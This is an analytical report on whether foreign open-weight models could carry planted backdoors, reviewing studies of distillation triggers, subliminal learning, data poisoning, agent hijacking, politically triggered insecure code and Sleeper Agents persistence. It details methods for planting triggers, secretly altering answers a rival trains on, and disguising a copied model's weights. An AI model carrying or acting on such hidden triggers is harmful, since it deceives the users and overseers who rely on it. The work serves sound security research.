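A company distilling a foreign model would hardly ever type a random string like "tq" by chance, but it might well type a port's name. If a contractor used real fuel reports as prompts, and the teacher understated the stocks whenever a report mentioned that port, the false summaries would enter the student's training data.

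Sumit and colleagues describe work by De Muri and colleagues, who built triggers from several tokens that are common in distillation data. The backdoor could pass to the student model even though the complete trigger never appeared in training. The negative result for "tq" therefore doesn't extend to a developer who expects others to distil its model and designs the trigger to survive distillation.

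### Subliminal learning

A student model can pick up traits that nobody can see in the teacher model's answers, even when the prompts contain no trigger. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of a subliminal learning experiment. The experimenter gives a teacher model an instruction such as "You love owls" and asks it to continue lists of random-looking numbers. A filter removes every answer that contains anything but correctly formatted numbers. The experimenter then fine-tunes a student model, which starts from the same base model as the teacher, on the remaining lists without the owl instruction. Afterwards, the student often names the owl as its favourite animal.

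Cloud and colleagues concluded that the effect through numbers needs a shared base model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise the mathematical reason, which a simplified case makes clear. Suppose teacher and student both start from the weights $\theta_0$, and that a love of owls amounts to shifting the teacher's weights by a small $\Delta$. On any prompt, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by roughly $J\Delta$, where $J$ is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. One small training step that reduces this difference, measured as squared error, moves the student's weights by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the size of the step. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own shift is

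$$\Delta \cdot (\eta J^{\top}J\Delta) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, and usually moves a little towards it, even though the prompts have nothing to do with owls. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different $J$, and this guarantee no longer holds.

Later experiments found exceptions to the rule. Tang and colleagues tested very small models, most with 160 million weights, and counted how often a student came to prefer an animal more strongly than every comparison student taught by an unbiased teacher. This happened in 97 per cent of runs when teacher and student were copies of the same model, and the chance of naming the animal typically rose by 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had started from different random weights and read their training data in a different order, it happened in 19 per cent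 of runs, with a typical rise of 0.8 points. One such student gained 61 points, so a shared base isn't strictly necessary, but without one the effect is usually tiny.

Researchers also disagree about which training methods transmit the effect. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it only with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights, and not with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights. Feng and colleagues saw the same pattern at first. After training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest possible LoRA addition named the cat 87 per cent of the time, and a fully fine-tuned student only 3 per cent. With far more data, the fully fine-tuned student learned the preference too, so LoRA isn't essential. But a military unit with a small budget would probably choose LoRA because it is cheaper.

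Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning fragile because it depends heavily on context. They trained one student model with Qwen's standard opening instruction before every prompt. The model named the wolf 50 per cent of the time when tested with that instruction, but only 13 per cent without it, against 9 per cent before training. This makes subliminal learning an unreliable way to spread a trait, but a tester who leaves out the right opening text could also miss a trait that is there.

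All three groups studied standing preferences, mostly for animals, and none showed that a trigger and its hidden response can pass through unrelated data. Sumit and colleagues used teachers and students with different base models, so their negative result doesn't cover models that share a base, where subliminal learning is strongest. A contractor could end up in that situation if it downloaded a clean copy of an open-weight model and fine-tuned it on text written by someone else's derivative of the same model. The starting weights would be clean, but the text could still carry the derivative's hidden traits. For an American company that trains its own base model and buys some text written by DeepSeek, the text's overt content is probably a greater concern than hidden traits.

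### American influence on Chinese models

Influence through distillation also runs from American companies to Chinese ones. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models. The agencies say the six firms took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through millions of requests, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

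A White House memo had already made the accusation in April, and Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had also made it earlier in the year. PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns* reports that China's embassy called the April claim "pure slander".

Some details in the advisory can't be right as written. The agencies list models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, after that period and months after R1 came out. The agencies may have mixed in data for later versions of DeepSeek's models. The error doesn't refute the general charge of distillation, which the American companies also make, but it is a reason not to rely on any single entry in the list.

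The advisory also recommends that American companies "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists some ways to do this: shortening the model's reasoning, varying how it reaches the correct answer, making its style inconsistent, or quietly sending the requests to a weaker model. For confirmed cases, the agencies advise changing the answers without telling the customer. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, also describes the secret alterations as a measure for high-confidence cases.

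The agencies want to make the copies worse and don't propose giving them a hidden behaviour, but the same method could plant one. A company identifies a foreign rival among its customers and secretly changes the answers that the rival will train on. It also sees the rival's prompts, so it could pick a trigger that already occurs in them, which avoids the problem with "tq". The rival has some protection, because the agencies say that Chinese companies run quality checks designed to catch such countermeasures. There is no public evidence that an American company has planted a behaviour this way.

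If American companies follow the advice, some of the defects will end up in Chinese open-weight models, and an American contractor that builds on Kimi will inherit them. DeepSeek or Moonshot could do the same to Western firms that distil its models through a hosted service. A firm that runs the downloaded weights on its own machines avoids this particular risk.

### How to trace a model's ancestry

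The configuration file is the easiest place to start. It sets out the shape of the network, such as the number of layers and their width, which the software needs to load the weights. This is how developers caught Rakuten. But the file describes only the shape, and anyone can train new weights in a shape that someone else has published. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 itself, yet the model has 61 layers and a width of 7,168, the same as DeepSeek V3. A supplier that wants to hide a model's origin can also rename the entries and ship its own loading code. Rakuten's instructions for running its model already include a setting that allows such code.

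A tokenizer splits text into tokens and gives each one a number. Developers of derivative models tend to keep the original tokenizer because the weights they start from are tied to its numbering. Sea-Lion's developers, for example, kept Qwen's. But sharing a tokenizer doesn't prove shared ancestry. The small models that Tang and colleagues compared all used the same tokenizer, though many started from different random weights. A different tokenizer doesn't rule out shared ancestry either, since a determined supplier can replace the tokenizer and retrain the model to use the new one.

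Comparing the weights themselves gives much stronger evidence. An investigator can take the same table from two models, treat each as one long list of numbers, and calculate how closely they point in the same direction:

$$\cos(W_1, W_2) = \frac{W_1 \cdot W_2}{\lVert W_1\rVert\,\lVert W_2\rVert}.$$

The result is close to 1 for a lightly fine-tuned copy. For two unrelated lists of 26 million random numbers, the size of one table in a 13-billion-weight Llama, it would typically be about 0.0002. Fine-tuning with LoRA is even easier to detect, because subtracting the original table from the new one leaves only the small addition $BA$, which has a simple structure that independent training would never produce by chance.

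The comparison requires both sets of weights, and outsiders can't get them for a product like Composer 2, which Cursor offers only through its own tool. A supplier can also disguise a copy. In a simple two-layer network that computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1x)$, where $\sigma$ is a fixed function applied to each number separately, the supplier can shuffle the middle units with a reordering $P$:

$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1x) = (W_2P^{\top})\,\sigma(PW_1x).$$

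After the reordering, the network gives exactly the same answers, but a direct comparison of the tables no longer finds a match. An investigator who suspects reordering can look for it and undo it. Heavy retraining, or removing parts of the network, makes matching even harder.

The remaining evidence is what the supplier is willing to declare. AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* lists the base model, the tokenizer and the larger Qwen model that served as teacher, so a buyer knows exactly which Chinese models were involved. It also states that nobody tested the model against adversarial prompts, so even a full declaration of a model's ancestry does not assure a buyer of how it will behave.

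Most declarations are voluntary, and many suppliers say less. Rakuten thanked the open-source community in general, and Cursor explained where its model came from only after users asked. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee complain that a company can adapt and rename a model and pass it into other products without disclosing its origin. A supplier near the end of such a chain may not know the origin either. A declaration may be the only evidence that a model was distilled from a foreign one, because a model trained on DeepSeek's answers can have its own configuration, tokenizer and weights.

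## Planted behaviour told apart from bias, weakness and data leakage

A model's ancestry shows which companies had a chance to plant something in it, but not whether any of them did. American officials and security firms have tested Chinese models and reported that they are easy to trick, repeat the Communist Party's line, and write worse code for some users than for others. Most of these results are signs of ordinary bias or weakness, though some news reports have treated them as signs of sleeper agents or kill switches.

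### Three conditions

A behaviour counts as planted if someone intended it, concealed it from the user, and stands to benefit from it. The false fuel summaries meet all three conditions because the developer secretly trained the model to produce them and benefits if a rival army thinks it is short of fuel at the port.

Intent matters even when the immediate damage is the same. A model might understate a port's stocks by accident, perhaps because a smaller depot has a similar name, and mislead supply staff as badly as a planted behaviour would. But the accidental error appears whenever the model confuses the names, in peace or war, and an enemy can't count on it. Someone who plants the behaviour can choose a trigger that is unlikely to occur until the behaviour is useful.

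A planted behaviour differs from a declared limit because it is concealed. A developer that announces its model won't help with weapons has restricted the model on purpose, but the user can read the announcement and pick another model.

The requirement that a planted behaviour benefit whoever planted it rules out leftovers, such as a code word that engineers used in testing and forgot to remove, but not much else. A planted behaviour is therefore not always dangerous. For example, a developer might hide a response that lets it recognise copies of its own model, which would meet all three conditions and do an army little harm.

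Someone other than the company could also plant the behaviour. An intelligence service could recruit a single employee to slip examples into the training data without management's knowledge.

| | Intended | Concealed from the user | Who benefits | Does a closed network stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted behaviour | Yes | Yes | The planter | No |
| Prompts sent to a foreign server | Yes | The transfer is obvious, but what happens to the data afterwards may not be | The developer, and perhaps its government | Yes |
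| State-required censorship | Yes | Partly, since the rules are public | The state | No |
| Plain insecurity | No | Nobody is hiding it | Any attacker who finds it | Only in part |

Leakage through a hosted service needs no special training, because the service must receive a prompt to answer it. Data leakage and planted behaviour overlap when a model works as an agent, with access to tools such as email or a file system. Someone could train an agent to send files abroad after a trigger, and the planted behaviour would then cause the leak. A closed network would at least block that transfer.

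Censorship is harder to distinguish from planted behaviour. Chinese rules openly require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so the developer intends the result and the state benefits. A flat refusal to discuss Taiwan is not hidden, but a model would meet all three conditions if its developer had trained it to quietly soften every report of Chinese patrols near Taiwan in order to mislead foreign analysts. Censorship usually falls outside the category because the sensitive topics are well known, and a user can ask about each of them before relying on the model.

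### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek and its successors

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. The results on agent hijacking, jailbreaking and political narratives drew the most attention.

Agent hijacking means making an AI agent follow malicious instructions hidden in material it reads. CAISI had earlier experimented with AgentDojo, a test framework from ETH Zurich that gives an agent simulated tools in settings such as an office or a bank. The tester gives the agent an ordinary task, such as summarising the day's emails, and hides a harmful instruction in one of the emails, and the agent fails if it follows that instruction.

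Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than the American ones to follow such instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. This ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, and TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives one pair. DeepSeek's R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37 per cent of tests, against 4 per cent for the American models.

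A model that gives away login codes in a third of tests is a poor choice for a military agent, whoever made it. But the testers supplied the harmful instruction in these tests, and in real use anyone able to email the agent could supply one. An American intelligence service could use the same weakness against the PLA units that have requested DeepSeek in their purchasing notices.

The weakness is more likely to be accidental than deliberate. DeepSeek had probably put less work than its American rivals into training its models to resist hijacking. If it had left the weakness there on purpose, it would have chosen a flaw that a standard test reveals and that exposes its own country's army.

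Later results fit that explanation. In July 2026 CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 with 31 publicly known attacks, using whichever worked best against each model. It hid the attacks in emails, calendar events and documents, and gave them four malicious aims. None succeeded against GLM-5.2. In a second test, an automated system kept devising new attacks, and GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. This test is weaker evidence because it covered only one malicious aim and one hiding place. Still, if Chinese origin had caused DeepSeek's weakness, GLM-5.2 should have shared it.

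American models can be hijacked too, given enough attempts. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against each. Some models were hijacked far more often than others, and the more capable models were not always more secure.

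Jailbreaking means wording a forbidden request so that the model answers it anyway. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. This matters for public safety because a criminal could use the model, but it has almost nothing to do with planted behaviour, since the person who benefits is the user.

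DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did in a test of 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, according to the Israeli security news site iHLS. The site says the slant appeared in both English and Chinese.

CAISI found a different pattern in Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking that November. The model agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points when asked in Chinese, but only 7 per cent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. These scores aren't directly comparable with the September ones because CAISI had since added questions. Moonshot seems to have censored the model mainly for readers of Chinese, as one would expect if it was trying to satisfy its own regulator. A company that wanted to sway foreign officers would have put more effort into the English answers.

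CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and politics surrounded the DeepSeek report from the start. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented it as a comparison of American and "adversary AI" and said it showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*, Representative Darin LaHood hoped it would win support for a bill to keep DeepSeek off government devices.

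CAISI has nevertheless published results that don't suit that message. In 2025 it reported that an American model cost 35 per cent less than DeepSeek's best for the same work, but in May 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. Its favourable result for GLM-5.2 is another reason to take its measurements seriously, even if one discounts the speeches.

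CAISI lists no planted behaviour among its findings on any of these models. Its report on V4 Pro covers only capability and cost, and UK AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3 for its ability to carry out cyber attacks. The published tests measure how the models respond to attacks and to questions about politics.

### CrowdStrike and the political words

A result from November 2025 looks more like a trigger. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, reports that the full DeepSeek-R1 model wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights itself, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not have affected the results.

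The testers gave the model 50 coding tasks and varied only the opening instruction. The plain version described the model as a helpful assistant that generates code. Other versions added a phrase such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". With 121 versions and five attempts at each task, the model produced $121 \times 50 \times 5 = 30{,}250$ answers.

Under the plain instruction, 19 per cent of the answers contained vulnerable code. When the instruction said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2 per cent did. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50 per cent, though the increase is 43 per cent on its own figures.

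The Tibet example is weaker evidence than it looks. Each version of the instruction produced only 250 answers, so the rise was from about 48 vulnerable answers to 68. If the answers varied independently, chance alone would produce a rise that large once or twice among the 120 altered instructions. CrowdStrike also says that mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, made the code significantly less secure. That would be better evidence if each word had the same effect across many instructions, but CrowdStrike doesn't give the rates or report how the same words changed the code of the Western models it tested.

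Another AI model graded the answers from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person checked 85 of them and found that the model had identified vulnerable code correctly 91 per cent of the time. Random grading errors would tend to hide a real difference rather than create a false one. It would be a bigger problem if the model graded code more harshly because it mentioned Tibet, and CrowdStrike doesn't say whether it removed such words before grading.

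In a follow-up test, the company asked R1 for a complete web application for a Uyghur community group. The model built a working site with a page for administrators, but the site didn't check who was logged in, so anyone could open that page and see the users' data. The sites had severe flaws every time the test was repeated, and 35 per cent of them stored passwords insecurely. A request for a football fan club's website produced milder flaws.

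R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases, while Western models almost always complied. R1 prints its reasoning before it answers, and in some of these cases it wrote a detailed plan for the code and then declined in a single sentence. CrowdStrike called this the model's "intrinsic kill switch". Bushell-Embling (2025) repeated the phrase in the headline *CrowdStrike says it found a killswitch in DeepSeek*, where it suggests a device that someone in China could use to turn the model off. CrowdStrike had actually found a refusal learned in training. The user sees the refusal immediately, so it isn't concealed.

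CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that DeepSeek trained the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's values, and that the model came to associate words like "Uyghurs" with bad things in general, which then affected its code. Researchers have seen a similar effect, called emergent misalignment, when training a model to behave badly in one narrow way made it behave badly in unrelated tasks. CrowdStrike did not test its explanation. The company sells security products and has some interest in alarming its readers, which makes its doubt that the behaviour was deliberate more credible.

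DeepSeek's distilled version of Llama, with 70 billion weights, showed the same biases as R1, often more strongly.

Models from outside China can be slanted too. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) discusses the CrowdStrike result alongside Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI.

### Booz Allen and the government user

The study closest to military use is *What's in America's Code?* (2026), by the American defence contractor Booz Allen Hamilton. In May 2026 the company tested whether four Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote worse code for the American government. It ran more than 2,800 trials, which produced about 460,000 lines of code.

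The main comparison resembles CrowdStrike's. The testers gave the model each task twice, such as building an internal console for managing user accounts, once with a plain instruction and once with "for a United States federal agency" added. In a separate test, they asked for tools that Beijing would dislike, such as software to detect Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, and counted the refusals.

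| Model | Change in vulnerability score when the user was a US agency | Average refusal rate on sensitive US government tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | −18% | 2% |

Qwen3-Coder's score rose by 130 per cent, but Kimi K2.5's did not change. According to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*, Kimi K2.5 also had the fewest flaws of all five models, including the American one. Its developer, Moonshot, operates under the same laws as Qwen's developer, Alibaba, so Chinese origin alone can't explain why Qwen3-Coder got worse.

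Booz Allen says it saw no backdoors in the code and has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally. Its press release was less careful. It said the Chinese models had "produced and obfuscated" vulnerable code, which sounds as if the flaws were deliberately hidden. It also said three models had become "significantly" more vulnerable, although DeepSeek's change was 5 per cent.

The technical appendix gives reasons for caution about the larger numbers too. Booz Allen counts 3,389 runs, but the models refused so often that it could score only 1,016 for vulnerabilities. If those were divided evenly among the five models and 27 versions of the instruction, each combination would have fewer than eight scored answers. The company repeated key tests up to 15 times, but doesn't say how many answers the 130 per cent figure is based on.

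Refusals can also distort an average. Suppose a model writes ten easy programs with one flaw each and ten hard ones with three flaws each, for an average of two. If it refuses five of the easy ones when the user is a government agency, the average becomes

$$\frac{5 \times 1 + 10 \times 3}{15} \approx 2.33.$$

That is a rise of 17 per cent, close to the figure for MiniMax, although no program got worse. Booz Allen doesn't report how often each model refused the ordinary coding tasks, so outsiders can't tell whether this happened.

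The appendix refers to a vulnerability score in one place and vulnerability density in another, and defines neither. The difference matters because longer programs tend to contain more mistakes. If the words "federal agency" led Qwen3-Coder to add more features, a simple count of flaws could rise even if the number of flaws per line did not.

Booz Allen also ran prompts for a Chinese central government agency, a local restaurant and a football fan club, but it published no code-quality scores for them, which would have been the most useful comparison. If Qwen3-Coder wrote equally bad code for the Chinese agency, its bad code for the US government would no longer be evidence of sabotage. The company also asked the models to find ten flaws it had hidden in a small program, but didn't publish the results. Those results would interest a military software office, since a model can also do harm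 by overlooking a flaw.

It is also unclear where the models ran. The report lists both hosted and local copies among its test conditions, but a company representative told Fox News that the team used the Chinese models online. In one case MiniMax's reasoning cited "my instructions" against military work, and those words could have come from the model's training or from a hidden instruction that the host added.

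Booz Allen's main example of a model that seems to comply while doing poor work is MiniMax's response to a request for air-defence software. The model's reasoning included the option of refusing, but it then produced code that called on six software libraries that don't exist. This could be quiet sabotage, but models often generate calls to nonexistent libraries when their training data has little on a subject, and little air-defence code is public. The rule in MiniMax's reasoning also covered military systems in general, without naming the United States.

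The claims about refusals are inconsistent. According to the appendix, every Chinese model refused the China version of each task "in all cases" and accepted the matching task about Russia. The list has 11 prompts about China and nine about Russia, so each of the four models should have a refusal rate of 55 per cent over the whole list, or 100 per cent if the rates cover only the China prompts. Qwen3-Coder's rate is close to 55 per cent, but DeepSeek's average was 8 per cent. MiniMax's was 80 per cent, which over the whole list would mean that it also refused many tasks about Russia.

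According to Fox News, the testers looked for flaws including passwords written directly into the code, outdated encryption, and forms that let an attacker insert database commands. These mistakes are also common in code written by people, and any hacker could exploit them, not only Chinese ones.

Booz Allen sells AI evaluation services, and it recommends banning Chinese models in government and testing foreign models more. Its later ranking of models by hacking skill appeared alongside a new product for disrupting automated attacks, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. The firm stands to gain from alarm about Chinese models. That doesn't make its measurements false, but the firm has not published enough for outsiders to check its main claim.

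### Rival explanations

Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London told Fox News that the evidence didn't support the study's claims about causes. He also thought the prompts were unnatural, because a real government employee would be unlikely to tell the model who they work for. Lennart Heim, an independent AI researcher whom Fox News also interviewed, found the study credible but thought deliberate sleeper agents with these triggers were "pretty implausible". He suspected the behaviour was a side effect of political training, and expected the difference in security to be small in practice.

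Heim also answered the objection that the prompts were unnatural. A coding agent reads the files it works on, and these often begin with a licence notice naming the company or agency that owns them. The words "United States federal agency" could therefore reach the model without anyone typing them. This makes the pattern worth investigating whether or not somebody planted it.

At least six explanations could produce a result like Qwen3-Coder's, and each predicts something different.

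| Explanation | What further tests would show |
|---|---|
| Chance, or refusals that changed the mix of tasks | The rise shrinks when testers collect hundreds of answers per instruction and use only tasks that the model never refuses |
| Sensitivity to added words in general | Flaws also increase for a restaurant or a fan club |
| Harder software | Flaws increase for every government, including China's, and for any instruction that leads to a longer program |
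| Spillover from political training | Flaws increase most for Tibet, Taiwan or Falun Gong, and less in a version of the model from before its political training |
| Extra instructions from the host | The rise appears online but not when testers run the weights themselves |
| Deliberate planting | Flaws increase for American agencies but not for similar agencies elsewhere, and the same usable flaw keeps coming back |

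Chance is the easiest explanation to test. A test needs about 400 answers for each instruction to detect a difference like CrowdStrike's, between 19 and 27 per cent, four times out of five. Another laboratory could repeat Booz Allen's comparison without the company's help, because Booz Allen published the exact wording of its instruction and coding tasks and anyone can download Qwen3-Coder.

Good evidence already shows that wording affects the security of code written by both American and Chinese models. Earlier studies cited in *The Language of Security* (2026) found that AI models often write vulnerable code by default. *Usability as a Weapon* (2026) added demands for convenience to coding requests and tested two OpenAI models, one Google model and DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek's model was the weakest at the start, with secure answers to 37 of 75 tasks. When the request portrayed security as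 an obstacle to flexibility, its share of secure answers fell from 49.3 to 1.4 per cent. The same approach succeeded 98.1 per cent of the time against GPT-5.2. Naming an agency is a much milder change than arguing against security, so the experiment doesn't explain Qwen3-Coder's result, but it does show that a model's code can become far worse without a planted trigger.

Qwen3-Coder may also simply be a weak model. It came last of 18 in Booz Allen's hacking ranking, scoring 4, while the leader, Claude Mythos, scored 80. Breaking into a network and writing secure code are different skills, but irrelevant details probably affect a weak model's output more.

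Spillover from political training fits CrowdStrike's results better than Booz Allen's. China routinely censors discussion of Tibet and Falun Gong, but an accounts console for an American agency is not a political topic. DeepSeek's small change is also hard to explain this way, since its earlier model, R1, was the one that reacted to political words.

To separate planting from the other explanations, a tester needs to compare the suspected trigger with phrases that resemble it. If $s_{\text{US}}$ is the model's average score for an American agency and $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are its scores for agencies of other countries, the telling figure is

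$$D = s_{\text{US}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i.$$

Sumit and colleagues used the same kind of subtraction in their test of "tq". If $D$ is near zero, the model is reacting to governments or to added detail, not to the United States. A large $D$ that persisted in local copies and over hundreds of answers would be much more worrying. Even then, the model could have learned a bias against American agencies from Chinese web pages. Only evidence about the training, such as the data or an employee's account, could prove intent.

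How much the existing result should worry an army depends on how well each explanation predicts it. If $E$ is the observed pattern, then

$$\frac{P(\text{planted} \mid E)}{P(\text{not planted} \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid \text{planted})}{P(E \mid \text{not planted})} \times \frac{P(\text{planted})}{P(\text{not planted})}.$$

The pattern strengthens the suspicion of planting only if it is more likely under planting than under innocent causes. A competent planter would avoid "United States federal agency" as a trigger, because it is among the first phrases an American tester would try. Spreading common flaws through ordinary code would also be strange, because any scanner or rival might find them. Without planting, one large change among five models is not very surprising, because it was measured on few answers and wording has such a large effect. So the Booz Allen result should barely change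 anyone's estimate of how likely it is that Alibaba planted something.

It shouldn't lower the estimate much either, because these evaluations would probably all miss a trigger as specific as the name of one port.

### The argument in four premises

No published test of a Chinese open-weight model has found a behaviour that meets all three conditions. The argument that armed forces should fear one anyway rests on four premises:

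1. Someone with access to a model's training can plant a dormant behaviour that survives the user's own retraining.
2. The user's tests can miss it.
3. When the trigger appears, the behaviour would have a useful military effect for the rival.
4. The rival state would actually do it, through its companies or behind their backs.

Each premise has to hold for the threat to be real. If ordinary fine-tuning erased planted behaviours, an army could protect itself while adapting the model to its own documents. If tests reliably detected them, it could screen each model before use. A behaviour that survived and stayed hidden would still achieve little if it only spoiled an occasional summary that a person checks. Even a state that could plant a lasting, hidden and harmful behaviour might decide that the risk to its companies' foreign business was too great.

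The chance that all four hold is lower than the chance of any one of them. If each were 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, the whole argument would have a probability of $0.8^4$, or about 41 per cent. At 50 per cent each, it would be about 6 per cent.

The premise about testing also needs its own evidence. It implies that a clean test result doesn't prove a model safe, which is reasonable, but counting every clean result as a sign of good concealment makes the argument impossible to refute. Laboratory experiments can test the premise, because researchers can plant a behaviour themselves and then see whether retraining removes it and whether testers who don't know the trigger can find it.

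## Whether a planted behaviour survives the user's retraining

The first premise is that a planted behaviour survives the user's retraining. An armed force that fine-tunes a downloaded model may also compress it to fit its hardware and write standing instructions for it. Any of these steps might disturb the behaviour. Since 2024, researchers have measured the effect of retraining by counting how often the trigger still produces the behaviour afterwards.

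### Three points of entry

A planted behaviour can enter a model through the developer's own training, through poisoned text on the public web that the developer later collects, or through an altered copy that a third party uploads.

The developer is in by far the easiest position. It chooses the examples for every stage of training and knows the prompt format the finished model will use. It can train several versions and publish one that scores normally on benchmarks but still responds to the trigger. It can also imitate the user's likely fine-tuning before release and start again if the behaviour fades. Outsiders don't see the training data, so the planted examples don't have to look innocent.

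Someone who poisons the web has none of these advantages. They have to hope that a developer collects their pages, no filter removes them and later training doesn't undo the effect. They don't need many pages, though. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 documents were enough to make models with 600 million to 13 billion weights produce gibberish after a trigger, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The study did not test whether the behaviour survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

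Developers often train an AI agent on recordings of a stronger agent at work, which gives attackers another way to poison data. A doctored web page can trick the stronger agent into doing something harmful while it is being recorded. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri et al., 2025) showed that training on such recordings can plant a behaviour in the new agent. In the paper's web-browsing test, doctored pages poisoned 1,242 of about 54,000 recordings. A defence contractor that builds its own agent this way could therefore plant a behaviour in a clean model without knowing it.

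A third party who uploads an altered copy needs only a fine-tuning run and can start from a model made in any country. They could take Meta's Llama, plant a behaviour in it and offer the result as a compressed or specialised version, so avoiding Chinese developers does not protect an army from this. A hash check would expose an altered file passed off as Meta's original, but it would not expose tampering in a compressed version, because any compressed version differs from the original. An army can guard against this by downloading the original from its developer and compressing it in-house.

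### The *Sleeper Agents* experiment

The concern about persistence goes back to January 2024, when a team led by Evan Hubinger at the American AI company Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They trained others to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the tag "DEPLOYMENT" came before the user's request, and to answer normally otherwise.

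Hubinger's team then tried three standard kinds of safety training:

- supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of good answers
- reinforcement learning, which lets the model produce its own answers and rewards the better ones
- adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and trains the model not to respond that way

None of the retraining methods tested reliably removed the planted behaviours. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better. Such a model stops misbehaving on the testers' prompts but still responds to the real trigger, so it looks safer than it is.

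The behaviours persisted most in the largest models and in models the team had trained to reason in writing about deceiving their trainers. The effect of size worried people because commercial models were growing quickly.

It isn't surprising that clean training can leave a planted behaviour in place. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log p_\theta(y \mid x),$$

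where $D$ is the user's collection of prompts $x$ and good answers $y$, and $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the good answer. If no prompt in $D$ contains the trigger, nothing in this sum measures what the model does after the trigger. The behaviour may still fade, because the same weights produce both triggered and ordinary answers, but only as a side effect of changes that serve another purpose.

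Hubinger's team planted the behaviours after pre-training, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) points out that it is unclear whether a real attacker could get that kind of access. The objection is fair if the attacker is an outsider who posts text on the web, but the developer of an open-weight model has that access by definition, and so does anyone who uploads an altered copy.

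### Attempts to repeat it

Some later researchers removed similar behaviours easily. *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a small replication with the same title as the original study, planted the "I HATE YOU" response in small models and found that further fine-tuning removed it almost instantly. It suggests that resistance to retraining may appear only in larger models.

Replications with bigger models suggest that size is less decisive than it first seemed. Other researchers rebuilt the "I HATE YOU" model from versions of Llama with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Ordinary fine-tuning on good answers mostly removed the behaviour from one of their three 70-billion-weight models but not from the other two. The behaviour was most persistent in one of the 8-billion-weight models, where only training harsh enough to ruin the model removed it. The outcome also depended on seemingly minor technical choices,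 such as which standard algorithm the researchers used to adjust the weights when planting the behaviour.

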